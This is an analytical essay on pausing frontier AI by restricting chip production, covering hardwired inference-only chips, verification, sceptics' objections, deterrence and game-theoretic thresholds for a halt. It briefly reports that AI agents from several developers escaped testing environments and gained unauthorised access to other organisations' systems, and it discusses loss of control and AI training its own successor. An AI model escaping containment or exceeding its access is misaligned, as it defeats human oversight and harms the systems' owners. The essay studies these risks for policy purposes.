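Engineers can correct a fault in an ordinary model after release, but they cannot rewrite weights fixed in silicon. The HC1 allows some changes by storing "adapters" in rewritable memory. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's behaviour. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a typical adapter might have 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Regulators would have to approve adapters as well as models, because otherwise people might not be using the model that was approved.

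A chip could instead load new weights only if they carry a regulator's digital signature, much as phones check that software comes from an approved source. Developers could then correct faults without replacing the hardware. But the chip would have to store the weights in ordinary rewritable memory, so the protection would depend on its security system. Neither the interview nor the column discusses which method the regulator should prefer.

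The choice of approved models would also affect competition. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists because nobody could train a rival model. They want regulation to stop these companies from exploiting that position.

### Replacing the chips already installed

Building the restriction into new chips doesn't affect the training-capable chips that companies already own. The Berkeley proposal is to phase these out as production of inference-only chips increases. In the meantime, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody uses them for training.

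Fithian expects registration to work because AI chips leave long paper trails. Manufacturers record their sales, and businesses that buy expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities to deduct the cost. These records are a good reason to think that most commercially owned chips can be found, but they give two rival governments less reason to trust each other, because a government can keep a secret project out of its own tax records. MIRI expects China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

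Larger clusters are also easier to find. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to find the large clusters now used for frontier training than chips scattered across many small sites.

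Replacement would take years. Neither the interview nor the column gives a timetable, but suppose owners replaced a fifth of today's stock each year. After four years, old chips equivalent to 4 million H100s would remain, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000 H100s. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, so fewer clusters could match the one that trained Astra. Still, a census that missed only 5% of today's stock would miss the equivalent of a million H100s. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census.

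Hardwired chips could speed up the replacement. The HC1 doesn't need HBM or advanced packaging, and AI already uses most of the world's capacity for both. AI chips account for only about an eighth of advanced processor output, so factories could make more hardwired chips by shifting capacity from other products. Chip designers would first have to develop versions for much larger models, and hardwired chips would compete with phone and computer chips for factory capacity.

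During the transition, governments could require owners to use their existing chips for inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar stopgap, in which American companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers until the government has rules that allow training to resume. Checking such a rule is harder between rival states. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably need some time before they are reliable.

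Some training-capable chips could be kept for some of the research that requires training. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves", sites under international control where researchers could use these chips for declared and transparent work. MIRI's agreement has a similar exception that would let its technical body authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

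The preserves would concentrate scarce training-capable chips in known places, where the host government might seize them if the agreement collapsed. Research done there could also help people train models with less computing power, particularly if the results were made public for transparency. Governments would therefore have to control what researchers studied there as well as who owned the chips.

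### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to complete tasks. The model first makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts can take much of the total computation because a model may write thousands of words before it receives a single score.

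Suppose this stage takes 80% of the work. Developers who moved it to inference-only chips would need training-capable chips for only the remaining 20%, so they would need 20,000 of them instead of 100,000. A hidden project would be correspondingly smaller. The real share varies with the task, but any large share weakens the claim that training needs a vast number of training-capable chips.

Hardwired weights provide a partial defence. In reinforcement learning, the weights change repeatedly, and the next attempts should come from the updated model. A chip with permanent weights can only run the old model, unless its adapters can carry the changes. A chip that accepts new weights could help with the whole process if its security system allowed it. Neither the interview nor the column addresses reinforcement learning, though Holliday does argue that inference-only chips would stop an AI from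 training its successor, just as they would stop a human developer.

People can also get more from a model without more training. Developers have found that models often answer better with more computation per question, an approach known as inference scaling. MIRI treats OpenAI's o-series, which introduced this approach, as an early sign that controls on large-scale training may become less effective. *The Closing Window* goes further and classes new paradigms and inference scaling as almost impossible to reverse. If hardwired chips made inference much cheaper, companies could give approved models more computation per question and run far more copies of them, so people could keep doing more with these models even though the pause had fixed their weights.

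Whether this is acceptable depends on which models exist when the pause begins. MIRI argues that governments must stop before anyone trains a system that could do catastrophic harm through inference, or one that could automate much of AI research. After that, they would have to control inference too, which would require more intrusive measures. The Berkeley plan partly addresses this by letting a regulator withhold approval from a dangerous model, but the regulator would need tests good enough to recognise one. Existing training-capable chips could also run an unapproved model until their owners replaced them.

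### Checking that a chip is inference-only

Inspectors would need to know that a chip design could not practically train a model and that the factory was making only that design. MIRI notes that it is hard to tell what a chip can do from its appearance. Inspectors under MIRI's plan would have a simpler task than those under the Berkeley plan, because they would only need to tell AI chips from other chips by their high-bandwidth memory and matrix circuits.

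Those signs would not reliably separate an inference-only chip from a training-capable one, because a flexible inference chip might have both. A hardwired chip like the HC1 would be easier to recognise, since it has no HBM. If governments approved only such chips, inspectors who found HBM going into new AI chips would have good reason to suspect a violation. However, users would need new hardware whenever they wanted a different model.

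Engineers would also need time to develop secure chips. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that ideal hardware for monitoring chips would take two to five years to develop. This hardware would have to withstand a capable state that cheated in secret but feared getting caught. Putting it into newly made chips might take about four years, although MIRI thinks adding it to existing chips could take only one or two. These estimates are for monitoring equipment, not inference-only chips, but if inference-only chips took as long, a ten-year pause would depend on inspecting old chips for much of its first half.

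Eichengreen and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor chip fabrication strictly. But neither they, in their column, nor Holliday and Fithian, in the interview, explain how inspectors would confirm that a design was inference-only. The plan depends on hardware that is promising, but nobody will have shown that it can't be used for training until someone has tested it against serious attempts to do so.

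### Why the authors expect a decade

The estimate of a decade or more is based on the size of the violation that would matter. Training a small model on one computer might be impossible to detect, but it would not advance the frontier. Eichengreen and colleagues estimate that a government would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra. Throughout that time, it would have to convince the world that it was using the chips for something else, such as profitable inference. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. During the pause, the supply of training-capable chips would shrink, and the concentrated supply chain would make it hard for anyone to restart production.

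According to Holliday, the full ten years would require both the United States and China. Each would have to want a pause if it could confirm that the other was complying. Under those conditions, the authors compare the agreement to a repeated game, in which players can respond to what the others did before. A government that cheated might gain at first but lose more later, when the other side also resumed training. This reasoning works only if governments care enough about the future, and the authors list impatience in Washington and Beijing among their caveats. It also assumes that the other side will have a chance to respond. A leader who expected a secret superintelligence to bring permanent control would have less to fear from retaliation.

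Growth in computing power could shorten the pause as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. If both countries kept adding computing power during the pause, one that secretly resumed training could reach the frozen frontier sooner from the same starting capability. The other would then have less time to detect the violation and respond.

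The hardwired pause would avoid much of this problem if new chips could not contribute to training. If they could be converted for training, or could do most of the computation for reinforcement learning, each year's production would shorten the warning time, as it would under Plan A. The power to cap annual production in MIRI's proposal would then help, and the Berkeley plan could adopt a similar cap, though this would somewhat disadvantage users.

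Even if inference-only chips worked perfectly, gains in training efficiency would remain a problem. Eichengreen and colleagues say the length of the pause depends partly on the pace of those gains, and they accept that violations could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. MIRI cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for ten years, a training run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about two at the end.

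## The case that fear will not bring a shutdown

Every plan for a halt needs governments to want one, and skeptics have different reasons for doubting that fear will persuade them. President Trump and his advisers think leading in AI matters more than restraint. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the danger is exaggerated. Chinese state media treat talk of slowing down as a way to hold China back. Three American strategists who take the danger seriously expect frightened governments to threaten one another instead of signing a treaty.

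### Leadership as the prize

At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's chip plant in Phoenix, Arizona, on 4 December 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" and promised to keep America's lead, according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). SI stands for "superintelligence", Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, so he was talking about a race in AI generally, not only in machines far beyond human ability.

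While explaining why he likes the word, he said that AI "might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful. This is weak evidence of alarm, because he was playing on the word and named no precaution. Prensa Libre's *Qué hay detrás de la nueva fábrica de chips que Trump inauguró* reports that he also said in the speech that Americans do not give in to anxiety and panic over new technology.

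The strongest form of the argument is that AI will become a main source of military and economic power, so the country that leads can set terms for the others. A country that held back would give up that position to guard against a danger that may not exist. In September, Trump called the push for government action to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

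Trump also has a domestic reason to keep going, because he closely watches the growth and share prices that AI investment has been driving, according to Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, though it has no timeline for reaching that figure. In Phoenix, Trump complained that America's share of world chipmaking had fallen from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2016, and he presented the new plant as the recovery. The plant is meant to make 1.4-nanometre chips, several generations ahead of most of today's AI chips. Trump would have to reverse himself to shut down new leading-edge fabs, because he counts them among his achievements.

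Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, argues in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that Washington and Beijing would each presumably value an AI that finds weaknesses in software or strengthens their own hacking operations, so a limit on capability would take away something both want. He expects them to agree only on narrower matters, such as warning each other of serious incidents, testing models in common ways and checking the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones.

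Trump's argument is weakest where he assumes that the winner would control what it had built. If superintelligence killed everyone, the country that built it first would have won nothing. But a leader who accepted that this could happen might still choose to race unless he could be confident that China would stop too. He might think, for example, that superintelligence had a 10% chance of destroying his country, but that falling behind had a 50% chance of leaving it at China's mercy.

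### A deal that nobody could check

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI "czar" until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He thinks the United States cannot count on China to pause if it does. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. In June he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted.

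His main argument is about verification. He suggests that during the Cold War, Washington could check what the Soviet Union was doing with its nuclear weapons. With AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", he said in remarks quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). An American government that kept its word would then hand the lead to a Chinese government that might not.

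By his estimate, China trails the United States by six to nine months, so if it ignored a one-year pause and kept up its pace, it would end up three to six months ahead. This may overstate how fast China would move alone. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a charge that China's commerce ministry calls groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress would slow somewhat without new American models to copy.

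Sacks was also speaking about AI commitments in general, not about a halt to chipmaking. Advocates of a halt chose to target fabs partly because they expect factories to be easier to check than AI training.

Sacks is open to some agreements with China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that he said in May it was worthwhile to explore common interests with Beijing, such as keeping AI models away from "rogue actors". He cited an understanding from late 2024 that both countries would keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. Neither country had to give up much for this. A halt to chip production would require both to give up far more, so each would have a stronger motive to cheat and would need much better evidence that the other was complying.

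### Doubts about the danger

Huang disputes the danger itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI developers earnestly believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang answered that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He thinks existing laws on product liability and unauthorised computer access are sufficient.

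Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also questions the motives of the people giving the warnings. He dismissed recent AI fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to win business (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Later that month he said that the AI leaders calling for a slowdown must have ulterior reasons (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Sacks similarly calls the alarm a panic that political actors have an incentive to amplify before an election, and Trump blames "very negative forces" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*).

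Huang's motives are at least as open to suspicion. Demand for Nvidia's chips had raised the company's value to $5.3 trillion, which a production halt would threaten. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, he replied that Nvidia's success depended on the safe use of AI. That may be true of ordinary accidents, which damage a company's reputation, but it is no reason to think that Nvidia would recognise a rare catastrophe in advance. A self-interested person can still be right, so motives cannot settle the question for either side. Huang's 0% estimate is also for 2030 and does not cover the decades after it.

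Huang's view matters to a possible halt because Trump listens to him. When Huang lost his post in late 2026, Trump pressed Nvidia until it took him back, and claimed that he was essential to the American economy. In December, members of Congress from both parties questioned Huang about Nvidia chips being smuggled to China. They complained that too many had reached a rival but did not object to how many Nvidia was making.

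Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that making language models larger would not produce human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, and he thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. In his proposed design, the machine would choose the actions it predicts will best meet its objectives, and engineers would permanently fix some of those objectives. He therefore thinks people would design a machine's basic drives, rather than the drives emerging on their own and turning the machine against people.

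Since 2022, developers have started using reinforcement learning to train their models on long tasks, so LeCun's picture of a system that mostly predicts text fits them less well. His safeguard would also work only if engineers could write a cost function that captured what people really want, which many safety researchers consider the hardest part of the problem. If he is right that superintelligence needs a different design, nobody knows how many chips that design would take. Halting production of today's AI chips might then delay harmless products while doing little about the danger from superintelligence.

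Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control powerful AI from outside the model, by limiting what it can reach, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it off. They favor measures that help society withstand accidents and misuse over measures that keep the technology in few hands.

Reddy reports that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. He blames poorly designed tests, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better engineering can contain AI. But four leading developers failed at the kind of outside control their argument relies on. The incidents are good evidence that losing control of an AI system is a real problem, though they do not show that it would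 lead to extinction.

### Beijing's objection

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively.

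The state-run newspaper Global Times, unlike Guo, said that the purpose of a slowdown was to hold China back. Its *Targeting China’s AI* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that he wanted to choke China off first, widen the technological gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. Three days later, the paper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

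The objection has some force. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would slow down voluntarily from a position of strength, while China would have to slow down because it could not buy the chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety meant while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

A production halt would treat the two countries more equally, because American companies would also lose their supply of new chips. But by MUFG's figures, the United States would still have five times as much AI computing power as China, and under MIRI's draft treaty it could keep blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing could fairly say that the treaty formalized the containment Global Times complained of.

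Chinese officials are worried about AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own, warning that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system. He also described Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a danger to the country's critical infrastructure, KPBS reports. But this fear gives Beijing little reason to stop, because Chen was describing what other people might do to China with AI, not what China's own models might do.

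Other Chinese voices have left room for an agreement. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was a growing need for cooperation on AI. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin once the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. These statements are guarded, but they are less final than Sacks suggests when he claims that China has "already rejected" slowing down. A halt that visibly stopped Nvidia's production would largely meet the account's condition.

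### Threats instead of treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share many of the fears of those who advocate a halt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. All three worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research and each system quickly builds a better one. The country where this happened first might get so far ahead that no other could resist it.

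Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one country set out to begin such a project, its rival would have good reason to wreck it before it was finished. If the first country keeps control of the result, it can dominate the rival. If it loses control, the rival may be destroyed along with everyone else. The first country can foresee the sabotage and may decide not to begin. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age, and think the great powers are already close to it because large AI projects are easy to damage.

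The three describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI project is doing and where.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the model's weights or the chips, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Physical attacks: armed forces strike the data centres. The three think this would probably be unnecessary.
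5. Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell one another which actions would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They are sceptical of a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would expect the other to carry on in secret. They conclude that a race for superintelligence would invite attack, while Sacks starts from the same distrust and concludes that America should keep racing.

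They do not want to shut down chipmaking either. They would track AI chips much as governments track nuclear material, mainly to keep them from terrorists and hostile states, and would build more fabs in the United States to make it less dependent on Taiwan. Fabs would also make poor targets in an emergency, because a training run uses chips that are already installed, and destroying the factory that made them would not stop it.

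Critics of the comparison with nuclear deterrence include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under MAD, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it would attack first, against a country that had so far only done research. The victim might see this as unprovoked aggression and strike back, and two nuclear powers could end up at war over a project that might have failed anyway.

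In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that an intelligence recursion is a poor threshold for action. Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other will not tolerate, but a recursion has no obvious starting point, and by the time a rival recognised one it might be too late to intervene. He argued for clearer limits that would apply earlier. His criticism is persuasive, since AI companies already use AI in their research and can become more dependent on it without taking any single step that a foreign government would notice.

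In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold asked whether spies could see enough of a rival's AI progress for deterrence to work. They might count the rival's data centres and still miss a better algorithm that needed fewer chips. They would have to watch several companies at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than they could report it. Better spying might itself look like preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence, even if imperfect, is better than the alternatives.

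Arnold's point about algorithms also counts against a chip halt, because inspectors who watched only hardware would miss the same breakthrough. But unlike spies, inspectors could visit openly and demand explanations, so a government that saw something puzzling would have an option besides ignoring or sabotaging it.

Recent espionage does not show much deterrence. If the American agencies are right, Chinese developers were extracting capabilities to catch up. A country that can learn from its rival's project benefits from letting it continue, so it has less reason to destroy the project until it looks truly dangerous.

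### What real alarm would change

If leaders in both Washington and Beijing came to see AI as a desperate risk, Huang's argument would lose its influence first, because they would have concluded he was wrong. Sacks has left himself room to change his mind about the danger. In June he said that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but that the government should act if there was actually a problem.

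Fear would change Trump's argument only if it extended to American AI. A president who feared only a Chinese superintelligence would find "whoever wins SI wins" more convincing and would want more fabs in Arizona.

Sacks's argument about verification would still hold if leaders were afraid, because fear does not help anyone see inside a foreign data centre. Frightened leaders might accept weaker evidence of compliance, though. A president who thought the race would probably kill everyone could prefer a deal that caught most cheating to no deal. He would also expect less cheating from a Chinese leader who shared his fear. But he would have to judge whether that fear was genuine, since a government that wanted its rival to stop could pretend to be frightened.

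China's leaders would stop complaining about fear-mongering once they were afraid themselves, but they would suspect a halt was meant to contain China for as long as its terms favoured the United States. China might accept an unequal freeze to avoid destruction, but it would still bargain over the chips already installed and over who could buy ASML's machines.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang already assume that governments are alarmed, so alarm would not refute their argument. If only one government were terrified, it would have strong reason to sabotage a rival that saw no danger and kept building. If both were terrified, each would have reason to stop its own project, and the threat of sabotage could help enforce an agreement between them.

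## When fear leads rivals to agree

Two governments can both be terrified of AI and still race to build it, because each expects the other to carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps us work out how frightened they would have to be, and how much they would have to trust each other, to stop. Governments have faced similar problems with battleships, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with mixed results.

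### How much fear it takes

Suppose two states each choose to halt AI development or to race. If both halt, neither gains or loses. If one races alone, it has a probability p of losing control of its AI, a disaster in which both states lose D. Otherwise it wins and gains W, and its rival loses W.

A state whose rival has halted gets zero by halting too. If it races, it can expect to gain (1 − p)W and lose pD. Halting is therefore the better reply only if pD is larger than (1 − p)W, which is the same as:

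p > W / (W + D)

If winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −10, the threshold is a 1/11 chance of disaster, or about 9%. A leader who put the danger at 5% would race even if he were certain that the other side had stopped, while one who put it at 15% would stop.

The state's best choice changes if its rival is racing. If a second racer adds no danger, the chance of disaster is p whatever the state does, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. If the state halts, it loses whenever its rival keeps control of its AI, but if it races, it has an even chance of winning. Racing is therefore the best reply at any p below 100%, however much the state fears disaster.

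When p is below the threshold, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather both halt than both race. Above the threshold, they face an assurance problem, in which each wants to halt if the other halts and race if the other races. In this game, desperate-risk perception means estimating that p is above the threshold.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives the same formula. The threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement would need a chance of doom "well north of 50%". Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so the loser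 could not retaliate. His point about retaliation is good, but 50% is the right threshold only for a leader who thinks winning is as good as extinction is bad. Some leaders might come close to thinking so. One reader of the essay noted that superintelligence could allow an individual decision-maker to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a harder problem in 2024. He expected that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. In the formula, W would rise along with p. Suppose that new evidence doubled a leader's estimate of the danger from 10% to 20%, but also raised the value he put on winning from 1 to 5. The threshold would rise from 9% to 33%, which is above his new estimate, so he would switch from halting to racing.

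Both governments also have to share the fear. If Washington put the danger at 20% and Beijing put it at 5%, Beijing would race even if the United States stopped, so Washington would race too. The result would be the same if Beijing privately shared the 20% estimate but Washington didn't believe that it did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), likewise concludes that rivals need common knowledge of the danger and a way to verify each other's commitments.

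In their game, each country chooses between cautious and accelerated development, and an agreement becomes possible when the shared danger outweighs the extra gain from accelerating. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then gains the country 2.4 on average. If the shared danger it creates would reduce the country's payoff by more than 2.4, the country does better to stay cautious as long as its rival does.

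Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated version, in which countries earn money from AI while the race goes on. Cooperation is easier if countries earn more from caution than from speed during the race. A chip halt would be harder to agree on, because chip companies would lose sales every year. The danger would therefore have to exceed the prize by a wider margin.

### If racing itself adds danger

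The conclusion that a state should always race against a racing rival assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. Two hurried projects have more chances to go wrong than one, and each has less time for safety work. Suppose that W is 1, D is 10, and a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing disaster. If a second racer raised that chance above 19%, a state would do better to halt alone and accept the risk of defeat.

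In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in more detail. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe victory, before a state would pause. In their model, if the race is winner-takes-all, the states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state would join a rival's pause once catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. If the rival kept racing, the state would pause only once catastrophe was about 8.9 times as bad.

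Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed. A large gap between the states makes the leader happy to pause, since it gains little by hurrying, but the laggard may see cutting corners as its only chance. A laggard that is far behind will join a pause only if catastrophe is about 4.2 times as bad as victory is good. On this model, China would be harder to persuade than the United States.

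But in the model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, just more slowly and safely. A long halt to chipmaking would remove that chance. The United States, which has the most to lose from a halt, would therefore be less willing to stop than the model implies. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, which required little of governments.

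### How sure each side must be

Even above the threshold, neither government could be certain that the other had stopped. In the first game, halting is better when q, the probability that the rival has halted, is greater than (1 − p)W / pD. With W = 1 and D = 10, this gives the following results.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival has halted |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
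| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% |

More fear therefore makes up for weaker evidence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this idea in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that an agreement on superintelligence could work with imperfect verification. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that holds back alone gets 0, while its rival gets 2. With those numbers, each state would hold back if it thought there was more than about an 11% chance that the other would too.

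Katzke and Futerman derive these payoffs from an assumption that supporters of racing make, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished, an AI that escaped control could defeat its own country's armed forces, and whoever controlled superintelligence could overthrow democracy at home. Any government that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody built it.

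The argument is weaker if governments fear defeat as much as disaster. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might build superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control of it, if the state thought domination by a rival was equally bad and more likely. In the first game, defeat was only as bad as victory was good. If defeat were as bad as disaster, the 9% threshold would stay the same, but a state that put the danger at 20% would need to be 79% confident that its rival had halted, up from 40%.

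A leader may also think that his own country would be more careful than its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have treated the danger of uncontrollable AI as a reason to race, but finds it unclear how this was supposed to work. It criticises Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

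In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that rivals are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other side. It also helps if a race would do both of them great harm, and if each expects the other to cooperate. Fear of AI would make a race seem more harmful and exploiting a rival less rewarding, but a government that halted alone could still lose everything. Jervis also thought it mattered whether states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. They could not do this with AI chips, because the same cluster can serve a hospital or train a system for hacking.

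### What inspectors would learn

Inspections could provide the missing trust, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets, which the inspecting side could use to attack or to get ahead in an arms race.

In one mathematical model of arms control, a state could secretly arm and another can monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating would probably fail, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the monitored state was complying, the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat,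 because inspectors could look everywhere.

Iraq had ended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded his life. Inspections of his palaces could have helped an assassin. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that was desperately afraid of AI could make the same mistake about a rival that had in fact shut down its advanced chipmaking.

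Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept them at their own factories. Soviet leaders, for their part, concluded that their military was hiding incompetence more than secrets. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited inspections to far fewer sites. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would check whether missiles leaving the plant were banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

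Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years before. Political change like this can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

Fabs have some of the features that make inspection tolerable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the material comes from a few large plants while weapons work could happen at many military bases. Fabs are also few and large. In Taiwan and South Korea they belong to civilian companies in countries with a free press, so inspectors would discover fewer state secrets. Inspectors might use a sensor like the one used under the INF Treaty to check finished chips for high-bandwidth memory as they left a packaging plant.

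China would have more to hide. An American inspector inside a fab owned by SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, could see how far the company had progressed and where it got its equipment. Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. TSMC would worry about inspectors too, since a Chinese inspector might learn the methods that China has failed to copy.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of its findings, arms control is most likely to work when states can easily distinguish the military use and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need an enormous data centre and nobody would depend on it yet. AI chips meet the first condition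 only partly, and they don't meet the second because businesses already rely on them.

### The battleship holiday of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for a production halt. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning new fleets and feared a ruinously expensive building race that might end in war in the Pacific. In February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States gave up most of a huge programme already under construction.

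Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised in return not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer in its own waters. A Chinese government that had to accept a smaller stock of AI chips would probably want a similar concession.

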